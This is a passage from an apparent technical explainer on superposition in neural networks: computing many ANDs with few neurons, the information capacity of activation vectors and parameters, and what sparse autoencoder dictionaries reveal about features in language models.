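Elhage and colleagues expected large networks to show superposition too, with a mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to many. They were much less sure that the geometric shapes would carry over. Guo and colleagues suggest that if the critical width and the loss depend on feature statistics, measuring how loss changes with width in real models might reveal how many features natural language has.

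## Can a network compute with as many features as it can store?

The small networks in the previous section only had to reproduce their inputs, but the layers of a working network also have to combine features into new ones, such as "mentions a dog and is in French". A layer can compute more of these new features than it has neurons, which is called *computation in superposition*. In the best-studied tasks, however, the number of features a layer can compute grows roughly with the square of its width, while the number it can store can grow exponentially.

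### Why a new feature costs more than a stored one

A transformer can preserve a feature without any computation, because the residual stream carries it past the next layer. Moving a feature to another direction takes only a linear map. Computing most new features, such as the AND of two existing features, requires a nonlinear operation.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and we want a layer to compute "both are 1" as ax₁ + bx₂ + c. The result must be 0 when neither feature is present, so c = 0. It must also be 0 when only one is present, so a = b = 0. The result is then 0 even when both are present, but it should be 1. As in the earlier XOR example, a single neuron solves the problem by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

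The network's parameters also have to specify which two features go into the AND and where the result goes. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 possible pairs, so using one neuron per pair soon becomes impractical. Errors also add up. If interference shifts each reading by up to 0.1, the input to the AND neuron can be off by 0.2, and later layers that combine several such results have even larger errors in their inputs.

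### A limit from counting

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute many ANDs at once. Each network has M outputs, and each output is the AND of two input features. The same architecture must be able to compute any list of M such ANDs, with only its parameters changing from one list to the next.

The lower bound comes from counting. A network could output the ANDs of M different pairs of features in M! possible orders (M × (M − 1) × … × 1). The order matters because later layers interpret each output by its position. A given setting of the parameters always produces the same order, so the network needs at least M! different settings to cover them all. Almost all of these settings take at least about log₂(M!) bits to write down, which is roughly M log₂(M/2.718).

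For a million outputs this is 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 bits per output, close to the roughly 20 bits needed to pick one of a million positions.

The argument still works if the network makes mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on M inputs, one for each pair, with only that pair's two features active. (On a random pair, all the outputs would usually be 0, so a network that always outputs 0 could score well.) They then consider only orders that differ from one another on so many of these inputs that one can tell which order even a partly wrong network is computing. Error-correcting codes use the same principle. If the network may be wrong on 10% of the test inputs, a network with a million outputs still needs about 14.5 million bits.

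A layer that maps d numbers to d numbers has d² weights. With a fixed number of such layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the parameters hold on the order of d² bits. The width d must therefore be at least of order √(M log M), so M can be at most of order d²/log d.

For example, one layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights of 8 bits each holds 134 million bits, which limits M to about 6.3 million. Doubling the width raises the limit to about 23 million, less than four times as many. In the section on decoders, the same doubling increased the number of features that a linear map could distinguish, from 1.8 million to about 640 trillion.

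The bound holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, because its proof only counts parameter settings. But it applies to an architecture that must handle every list in the family. A particular list can require far fewer parameters, for instance if its order follows a simple rule. Adler and Shavit also see the bound as a limit on how far developers can compress a model without losing abilities. Shi and colleagues caution that applying the bound this way would require showing that the model's task fits the proof's assumptions.

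### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any list of M ANDs with a width of order √M · log M. This exceeds their lower bound only by a factor of √(log M). In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Each input feature has a random set of neurons, and the activation vector is the sum of the sets of the active features. Averaging over a feature's own set gives about 1 if the feature is active and a small number if it is not.
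2. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, called its *output channel*. Both of its input features add 1 to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron also adds a constant of −1. The total is 1 if both features are active, 0 if one is and −1 if neither is. ReLU turns the −1 into 0.
3. Averaging over the channel gives the value of the AND, plus small errors from channels that share neurons with it. The network writes the result to a new random set of neurons, and a threshold removes the remaining errors.

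The averages would produce long lists with one number per feature, but the network never has to store these lists. Reading from one set of neurons and writing to another are both linear, so they combine into a single d × d matrix. The final values are exact, so errors don't accumulate when the next layer uses them as inputs.

Output channels work well when each feature takes part in at most about M^(1/4) ANDs, where M is the number of outputs. For a million outputs, this limit is about 32. A feature above the limit would write to too many channels. When both features in a pair are above it, the network instead gives each feature one reusable set of neurons. It handles pairs with only one feature above the limit separately.

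The construction's main weakness is that its width grows exponentially with the number of features active at once. The basic version allows two, and allowing k multiplies the width by a factor of order k · 2ᵏ · log m. For ten active features, k · 2ᵏ alone is 10,240. The lower bound has no such factor, so a better construction may exist.

### Computing every pair at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues study a layer from which the AND of every pair of m features can be read. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and give it a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. A linear readout reads the AND of A and B by averaging the neurons connected to both.

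Suppose the layer has 1,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.1. About ten neurons then connect to both A and B. If A and B are the only active features, all ten output 1 and the reading is 1. If A is active with an unrelated feature C, about one of the ten also connects to C and outputs 1, so the reading is about 0.1 when it should be 0. If C and D are active, about one neuron in a hundred connects to both, so the average error is about 0.01.

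With 1,000 features, these 1,000 neurons would have to compute almost 500,000 ANDs, one for each pair. About 20 of the pairs would by chance share no neurons, and others would share too few for an accurate average, so Hänni and colleagues choose a connection probability that gives every pair enough shared neurons. Errors then come mostly from shared neurons that also connect to a third active feature, which make up a smaller fraction of the pair's shared neurons as the layer grows. For a fixed number of active features, a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² keeps every reading within ε of the right value.

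This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it saves neurons only when m is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. Those features form 500 billion pairs, but at ε = 0.1 the formula, without its unknown constant, gives more than one neuron per pair.

The result also assumes that each input feature arrives on its own axis. If the inputs are already in superposition, each neuron receives approximate values whose errors add up over its whole subset. The width then has to grow roughly with √m. (The abstract gives the larger figure m^(2/3).)

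### Why this doesn't break the counting limit

With one output for each pair, m features give about m²/2 outputs, so a width of √m is close to the fourth root of the number of outputs. Adler and Shavit's bound requires a width of at least the square root of that number. The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks.

Adler and Shavit's network must be able to compute any selection of ANDs and output them in any order, so its parameters have to specify both the selection and the order. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, and specifying which million of them to compute takes at least 5.6 million bits. Adler and Shavit's bound is weaker when the outputs are unordered, because there is less to specify. The all-pairs task has only one version, so the parameters don't have to specify which version to compute.

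In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, the readouts hold the information that identifies each AND, and the width does not include the readouts. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, makes the same choice in experiments on the all-pairs task, using a readout matrix so large that the number of parameters is not a bottleneck. But if a network has to send a million chosen ANDs to chosen directions in the next layer, the weights that do this are part of its parameters, so the counting limit applies again.

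Shi and colleagues point out that Hänni and colleagues' tolerance of errors cannot explain the smaller width. If every reading is off by less than 0.5, a threshold makes them all exact.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. For features A and B, the readout adds the outputs of neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those where the signs differ. When both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the first group responds more strongly. When at most one is active, the two groups respond equally on average and cancel.

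So finding an AND with a linear probe does not show that a network has learned or uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain why Samuel Marks was able to read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models in 2024.

A deep network also has to stop errors from growing across layers. Hänni and colleagues do this by alternating layers that compute ANDs with layers that reduce the errors in the results. They argue that a network of width d can then carry out a many-step logical computation with about d^1.5 features at each step, on nearly all sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues describe this argument as a proof sketch.

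### The cut-off and the definition of success

Capacity also depends on what counts as success. Li and colleagues consider a layer that stores m features in random directions, k of which are active, and reads the AND of every pair directly from the activation vector. Each AND has its own unit, which adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a threshold. The width d is the length of the activation vector and does not include these units.

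Without interference, the sum would be 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is. A cut-off above 1.5, the midpoint between 1 and 2, works better than the midpoint itself. Inactive features vastly outnumber active ones, so the largest error among the inactive features is bigger, and at 1.5 a false alarm is more likely than a miss.

Li and colleagues use two definitions of success. One requires the expected number of wrong outputs to be close to 0, and the other requires all outputs to be correct with high probability. The two can differ greatly because the ANDs share readings. If one inactive feature has an unusually high reading, its AND with every active feature may be wrong at once. Even if this happens very rarely, it can make the expected number of errors large.

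The table gives the width needed when m is far larger than k. The last column applies their more detailed formulas to a million features and a width of 4,096.

| What must hold | Cut-off | Width for enormous m | Active features at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near 0 | 1.5 | 16k ln(m) | 15 |
| All outputs very likely correct | 1.5 | 8k ln(m) | 17 |
| Expected number of errors near 0 | Best | 4k ln(m) | 23 |
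| All outputs very likely correct | Best | 2k ln(m) | 24 |

The eightfold difference between the first and last rows almost disappears at this size, and most of what remains comes from the cut-off. (The formulas become exact only for very large problems, so the last column is approximate.)

The cut-off also made a large difference in simulations. With 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, and a width 35% above the threshold for the best cut-off, every output was correct in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with a well-chosen cut-off, but in 2 with a cut-off of 1.5. In a more extreme setting with 1,024⁶⁴ features, all 4,096 trials were free of errors, although the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10¹⁹.

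According to the formula in the section on decoders, a layer of the same width can recognise about 61 active features out of a million. It can handle at most 24 if it has to read their ANDs directly. The limit is lower for ANDs because the cut-off has to separate the sum of the two lowest active readings from the sum of the highest active and highest inactive readings, so more extreme errors affect it. A network can avoid this lower limit by first recognising the individual features and then combining the cleaned-up values.

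The results also take up room in the next layer. If 24 features are active, 276 of the pairwise ANDs are true, far more than the 61 features that a next layer of the same width could recognise. A network that computes in several steps can therefore keep only some of the results.

These figures assume that the active features are chosen at random. If someone who knows the directions chooses which features are active, the required width grows with k² instead of k. The same is true for a fixed linear map that must read every combination correctly.

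### Does training find shared computations?

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each feature. The obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative ones. When the features were sparse, the network shared neurons between features instead. In one pattern, a neuron that helped compute one feature also raised the output for another, and a second neuron cancelled that error.

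Work on ANDs also provides some evidence. According to Adler and Shavit, a follow-up study with Dan Alistarh found output channels in small networks trained by the usual methods. Newgas's networks learned a different solution to the all-pairs task, with dense connections instead of small random subsets.

The most closely examined case first appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), as a test for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network received 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1 and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each. A residual connection supplied the x, so the network's 50 neurons had to compute 100 ReLUs.

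A simple solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature that is active has a positive value half the time, and the average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average squared error is 1/6. The average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this *compressed computation* because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

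In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. Braun and colleagues had placed the 100 features in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlapped slightly, so the residual connection mixed a little of every other feature into each output. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task was mathematically the same as having the neurons compute ReLU(x) plus a weighted sum of the features, which is linear and unrelated to computing the 100 ReLUs.

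They tested this explanation in several ways:

- Without the mixing, the network did no better than the simple solution on sparse inputs.
- Stronger mixing increased the advantage until the mixing weights had a typical size of about 0.03. Beyond that, the advantage shrank.
- When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss quickly returned to that of the simple solution.

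They also built weights by hand from the mixing terms alone. These weights beat the simple solution but not the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then got a similar network to share its neurons among features. They removed the residual connection, so that the task was exactly ReLU(x), and made two of the 100 features active on average. Trained with the usual squared error, the network again learned half of the features and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Stefan Heimersheim co-authored all three papers.

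The fourth power gives large errors much more weight than small ones. Four errors of 0.5 add as much to the loss as one error of 1 when squared, but only a quarter as much when raised to the fourth power, so spreading the error over all the features reduces the loss. By this measure, the simple solution's loss was about 28 times that of the trained network. The other powers above 2 that were tested, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

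The trained network gave each feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. A feature had large positive weights to the neurons in its code and small negative weights to the others, whose effect ReLU usually removed. To test whether the codes identified the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature's code. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the strongest output.

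Given the codes, three numbers were enough to define the weights of a network whose loss was only 13% higher than the trained network's. Codes designed by hand to overlap as little as possible did equally well, while purely random codes gave nearly twice the trained network's loss.

The result resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues but lacks their accuracy guarantee. Shi and colleagues report that the network's outputs were systematically too small, with about 81% of the correct slope. Shrinking the outputs also shrinks the errors that active features cause in the many inactive ones.

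*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks with widths of up to 400. The average squared interference that remains with the best linear readout was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum with the fourth-power loss, and 19 to 32 times the minimum with squared error. But random directions also come very close to the minimum, so a low value does not show that a network has learned an especially good arrangement.

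Squared error was enough to produce superposition in the storage experiments of the previous section, but here it led networks to ignore half of their features. Language models are trained with a different loss, *cross-entropy*, which depends on the probability they give to the correct next token. Neither comparison of squared and fourth-power errors shows which kind of solution cross-entropy tends to produce.

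## How much information can an activation vector and a set of weights hold?

A layer can have directions for billions of possible features and still carry only a few hundred bits about any one input. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so b bits can distinguish 2ᵇ possibilities. Counting bits gives limits that apply to every arrangement of directions and every decoder, and it works for weights as well as activation vectors.

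### The counting limit

Suppose each of the d entries in an activation vector can take L distinguishable values. The whole vector then has Lᵈ distinguishable states, so the most it can hold is

log₂(Lᵈ) = d · log₂ L bits

A 16-bit number has at most 2¹⁶ values, so a vector with 4,096 such entries holds at most 65,536 bits. This limit is proportional to the vector's width. No decoder can recover more, because it cannot distinguish two inputs that produce the same vector.

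The capacity of an activation vector also depends on the precision of its entries. With unlimited precision, a single entry could hold unlimited information in its decimal places, but in practice noise makes nearby values indistinguishable. Shi and colleagues give a limit of d · log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits for a vector of d entries between −R and R, when only values at least δ apart are distinguishable. With R = 1 and δ = 0.1, each entry has 21 levels, or 4.4 bits, and a vector of 4,096 entries holds about 18,000 bits.

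### Naming the active features

Specifying which k of m features are active takes log₂(m choose k) bits, because there are "m choose k" possible sets. For ten active features out of 100,000, there are about 2.75 × 10⁴³ sets, so specifying one takes 144.3 bits. That is 0.2% of the 65,536 bits above. Recording each active feature's strength on a 16-level scale would add 40 bits.

Since m appears inside a logarithm, doubling the number of possible features adds only about k bits, or ten in this example. Extra active features require many more bits. Even so, the counting limit would allow more than 7,700 active features out of a million at d = 4,096. In the section on decoders, sparse optimisation could handle about 370 and a fixed linear map about 26, so the geometry and the decoder limit the number of active features well before the bit count does.

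The exponential growth in that section also looks less dramatic when measured in bits. Doubling the width multiplied the number of possible features by more than 300 million, but it raised the information needed to identify the 26 active ones only from about 450 bits to about 1,190.

### Random codes

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, calculated how much a vector can hold when it is a sum of random vectors. Their network stores a sequence of symbols, such as letters, in one memory vector:

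1. Each of the D symbols in the alphabet has its own random vector.
2. At each step, the network applies a fixed transformation to the memory vector, much like a rotation, and adds the vector of the next symbol. The number of rotations a symbol has undergone marks its position.
3. To read the symbol from K steps ago, a decoder reverses K rotations, takes the dot product with all D symbol vectors and picks the largest.

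If the memory contains n symbols, each reading has a typical error of √(n/d), just as it would with n active features. The right symbol has the highest reading if its lead is bigger than the largest error on the other D − 1 symbols. That largest error grows roughly with √(ln D), so the network can store a number of symbols proportional to d/ln D. Each symbol carries log₂ D bits, so the logarithms cancel and the total information is proportional to d.

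The constant is about half a bit per neuron. For 4,096 neurons that is roughly 2,050 bits, or 3% of the theoretical maximum for 4,096 16-bit entries. Frady and colleagues found that many existing schemes of this kind reach the same value, and that a network trained to find its own codes did no better. This figure assumes a simple decoder that reads once and picks the largest result, so a decoder that also removed interference might extract more.

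If the network keeps adding symbols to its memory vector, interference eventually makes all of them unrecoverable. Shrinking the vector slightly at each step prevents this, but the network gradually loses older symbols.

### Packing a text into one vector

Trained language models can recover more information from a vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a single adjustable vector in front of each text and left the model's weights unchanged. They adjusted each text's vector for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict every token of that text.

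Specifying an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂ V bits, so a vector with d entries of b bits each can encode at most d · b/log₂ V arbitrary tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 entries of 16 bits and 128,256 possible tokens, the limit is about 3,860 tokens. The longest book passages that the model reproduced from one such vector with over 99% accuracy had 1,568 tokens.

The model could have predicted some of those tokens without the vector. On average, the vector increased the number of correctly predicted tokens by 1,094, or 28% of the theoretical maximum. For random sequences of words, the increase was 623 tokens, or 16%.

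The two kinds of text differ much less when measured in bits. If a model gives the correct next token a probability q, encoding that token with the model's help takes log₂(1/q) bits. The vector reduced the total by about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 bits for random words. The reduction was about 4,770 bits for fan fiction that appeared after the model's release, so memorised training data does not explain the result. If a text needed fewer bits than the model's limit, the vector could restore it perfectly. For texts that needed more, the reduction stayed roughly constant.

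The table compares these amounts for a vector with 4,096 entries.

| What limits the information | Bits in the vector | Bits per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 65,536 | 16 |
| Steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1 | 18,000 | 4.4 |
| Book text packed into Llama 3.1 8B | 4,870 | 1.2 |
| Random codes with a simple decoder | 2,050 | 0.5 |
| Naming 26 active features out of 1.8 million, with a fixed linear map | 450 | 0.1 |

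Width alone does not determine how much text a vector can hold. Kuratov and colleagues tested five transformers with about a billion parameters and a width of 2,048, and the longest text each could reproduce from one vector ranged from 128 to 512 tokens. This limit grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16.

This doesn't compress files efficiently, since the vector takes up more bits than the plain text. Some of those bits are redundant, because different random starting points led to very different vectors for the same text.

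Meeting the 99% threshold also doesn't guarantee that the model can reproduce the text on its own, as *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) showed. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy while giving the model the correct earlier tokens at every step. The remaining mistakes tended to be in the first two tokens, and when the model has to continue from its own output, one early mistake can ruin everything after it. In a repeat of the 1,568-token test, accuracy was 99.96% with the correct earlier tokens and averaged 40% without them.

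Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the text one token at a time until they could no longer find a vector that reproduced it perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, with a saving of about 4,390 bits, so most of the original capacity estimate holds.

They also tested how the amount depends on the model that reads the vector. They kept only the first few layers of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained them. With one layer the model could reproduce 119 tokens, with eight layers 625, and with all 36 layers 774. Most other models showed the same trend, though SmolLM2-1.7B did better with eight layers (455 tokens) than with all 24 (335).

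A packed vector is of little use except for reproducing its text. When Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of the original text, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the multiple-choice test HellaSwag fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, although a random vector in the same place did little harm.

### Bits per parameter

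Anything a model remembers from training has to be in its parameters. The same counting limit applies, so P parameters of b bits each can hold at most P · b bits. In experiments, training stores much less than this.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and a few other details. These details contain 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds a few more, so a million people come to about 55 million bits.

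As in Adler and Shavit's counting argument, a model that can learn any such dataset perfectly needs a different setting of its weights for each dataset. Allen-Zhu and Li extended this to imperfect models, using the probabilities those models assign to the names and details. The researchers ignored the rest of each sentence because phrases like "was born on" don't contain facts about a particular person.

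With 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth and width. At that rate, storing a million biographies takes about 27 million parameters.

Several changes lowered the figure:

- With only 100 exposures per fact, models stored about 1 bit per parameter.
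- Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits had almost no effect, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the figure to 0.7.
- When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures. Adding a marker to the useful texts reduced the loss to a factor of two.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings instead. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits and no patterns to learn. They measured how many bits the trained model saved in encoding its training data, and increased the amount of data until the total saving stopped rising.

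The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 in a 32-bit format. Doubling the precision therefore raised measured capacity by only 9%. Individual models in bfloat16 ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter. The commonly quoted figure of 3.6 comes from the same experiments. These figures are lower bounds on what the models could hold, since training may not find the best weights.

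In these results, doubling the width of a four-layer model from 128 to 256 increased both the number of parameters and the memorised information about 3.5 times, because most weights are in matrices whose size grows with the square of the width. The same change in width would only double the counting limit for one activation vector.

Under this limit, models trained on ordinary text can memorise very little of it. The models tested on random strings had far fewer than 8 billion parameters, but if 3.6 bits per parameter also applies at that size, such a model can hold about 29 billion bits. With 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages less once the data exceeded their capacity, and relied more on general patterns.

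### Why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the 2-bit figure from their models' predictions and tested quantization, the rounding of parameters, separately, although Morris and colleagues describe the figure as an estimate from quantization. The data and the training more likely explain why the two estimates differ. A model trained on biographies also has to learn sentence patterns and connect each detail with a name, and none of this counts towards its score, whereas every token in the random strings counts.

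Models of random strings also trained on each example more times. An eight-layer model with 6.9 million parameters can hold about 36,000 strings, and training on that many would repeat each string about 57,000 times. No experiment has separated these differences, so it is unclear how much each one contributes.

A third estimate, about 0.785 bits per parameter, is lower than both. It comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), which adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to two-layer transformers that had to memorise one random label for each four-token input.

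They also found that memorising becomes much slower as a model fills up. By their fitted formula, memorising a dataset takes about 15 passes if it uses 2% of the estimated capacity, and about 3,100 passes if it uses half. Measured capacity therefore depends on how long the researchers train the model.

| Training data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies written in sentences | Names and personal details | About 2 |
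| Random strings of 64 tokens | Every token | 3.5 (16-bit) or 3.8 (32-bit) |
| Random labels for four-token inputs | The label | About 0.8 |

### When memory seems to grow exponentially

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width. They made up random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with a separate token for each name and relation, and looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn them all. As they increased the number of facts from 45 to 49,920, each doubling eventually required only about two more dimensions of width.

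Memorising the largest set required a width of only about 19. The model that did this had 4,617 parameters, excluding the token embedding table, while the facts contained about 700,000 bits. Storing the facts in those parameters alone would take about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold.

The rest of the information is in the embeddings. Each name has its own embedding, and larger sets of facts had more names, so the embedding table grew to 99% of all the parameters. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues calculate 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts.

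They also varied the number of names while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. With 9,216 names and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 names and 96 relations, the embedding table was much smaller and the model needed a width of 45. Including the embeddings, these two models store about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, so the storage rate stayed near 2 while the required width changed more than sevenfold.

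*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows how much embeddings contribute to memorisation by comparing trained embeddings with fixed random ones. To memorise facts with 16 relations, a model needed a width of 128 with trained embeddings and 512 with fixed ones.

### Hopfield networks

The same distinction appears in Hopfield networks, which store patterns and can restore a damaged one. In the classical 1982 version, each of d neurons is either +1 or −1. The weight between each pair of neurons is the sum, over the n stored patterns, of the product of the two neurons' values, divided by d. To restore a pattern, each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input.

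When a network of d neurons is in one of its n stored patterns, each neuron's input is its correct value plus interference from the other patterns. This interference has a typical size of √(n/d), so the error rate stays fixed only if n grows in proportion to d. With 1,000 neurons and 100 random patterns, the interference is about 0.32, and fewer than one neuron in 1,000 gets the wrong sign. With 300 patterns, about one in 30 gets the wrong sign, and those errors disturb the other neurons at the next step.

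The 100 patterns contain 100,000 bits, and the network has 499,500 different weights, so it stores about 0.2 bits per weight. A network twice as wide can store twice as many patterns, each twice as long, but it has about four times as many weights.

Modern Hopfield networks can retrieve exponentially many patterns, according to theoretical work that Basareh and colleagues cite. These networks use the same calculation as a transformer's attention. The network takes the dot product of the input with every stored pattern, raises e to the power of each result, and averages the patterns using these numbers as weights.

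Exponentiation makes the best match stand out. If the input is one of the stored patterns, that pattern has a weight of e^d before scaling, while an unrelated random pattern has an average weight of about 1.54^d. At d = 64, a million unrelated patterns have a combined weight of about two ten-billionths that of the matching pattern.

But the network has to store all the patterns to compare them with the input. A million patterns with 64 entries each take up 64 million numbers, and two million take up 128 million.

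## What has been measured in trained language models?

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so anyone who wants to count them must first estimate them from the model's activation vectors. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate two-layer network that researchers train on activation vectors from a finished model. They call its list of directions a *dictionary* and each item on the list a *latent*. Each latent is an estimate of a feature and may not match one the model uses.

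In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, an encoder first calculates a strength for each of n latents from the activation vector h:

fᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + aᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the latent's probe vector and aᵢ is a constant. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the latents' directions v and a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + f₁v₁ + … + fₙvₙ

Training adjusts the probes, directions and constants to minimise the average of

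|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁|v₁| + … + fₙ|vₙ|)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most strengths to 0, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the lengths |v| in the second term, training could reduce the penalty simply by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction vector.

The dictionary needs more entries than the activation vector so that each activation can be described using only a few of them. For example, the red, green and blue directions from the section on decoders lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Red and green are enough to describe any point in the plane, but describing blue takes both of them (−1 red and −1 green). If the dictionary also includes blue, describing it takes only one direction.

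This expansion makes the activation vector easier to interpret, but it adds no capacity to the model. The encoder calculates every strength from h, and the model itself has no access to the dictionary.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. This was the first large demonstration that the method worked on a commercial model. Many latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

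| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. A dictionary with N live latents was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared at least about once per N tokens. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to be likely to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

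A model may have a concept even if no single latent represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

### Why the length of a dictionary is not a feature count

Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 latents per dimension, a common choice, which gave 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. The two numbers differ only because the models have different widths.

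Counting live latents is also unreliable, because one concept can split into several latents, as San Francisco did. Some splits may reveal finer concepts, but the training objective can favour splitting even when no finer concepts exist. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial vectors scattered around two centres in 100 dimensions. A 1,000-latent dictionary had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary over a wide range of λ.

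A related problem is *absorption*, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific latent already represents that concept. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", in perpendicular directions of length 1. With one latent for each, the word "short" activates both, and the activity penalty is 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone. The sum has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors the second arrangement because its penalty is lower.

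Researchers found this case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and removing the latent for "short" greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter.

Two training runs with different random starting points also produce different dictionaries, and how much they differ depends on the method. In one comparison of two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each, 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Other training objectives gave much less agreement. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that the unstable latents, taken together, cover subspaces that reappear from run to run. Different runs may therefore capture the same information even when they divide it into different directions.

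### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary that scores well has found the right directions. They made artificial vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth found 43%.

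The test packed many features into few dimensions. By the formula in the section on decoders, sparse optimisation would need about 130 dimensions to recover 20 active features out of 3,200, even with all the feature directions known. The result shows that reconstruction can be good even when the learned directions are wrong, but the failure rate may not apply to language models.

They then trained dictionaries on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B. In a control version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

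| Test | Normal training | Directions held near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

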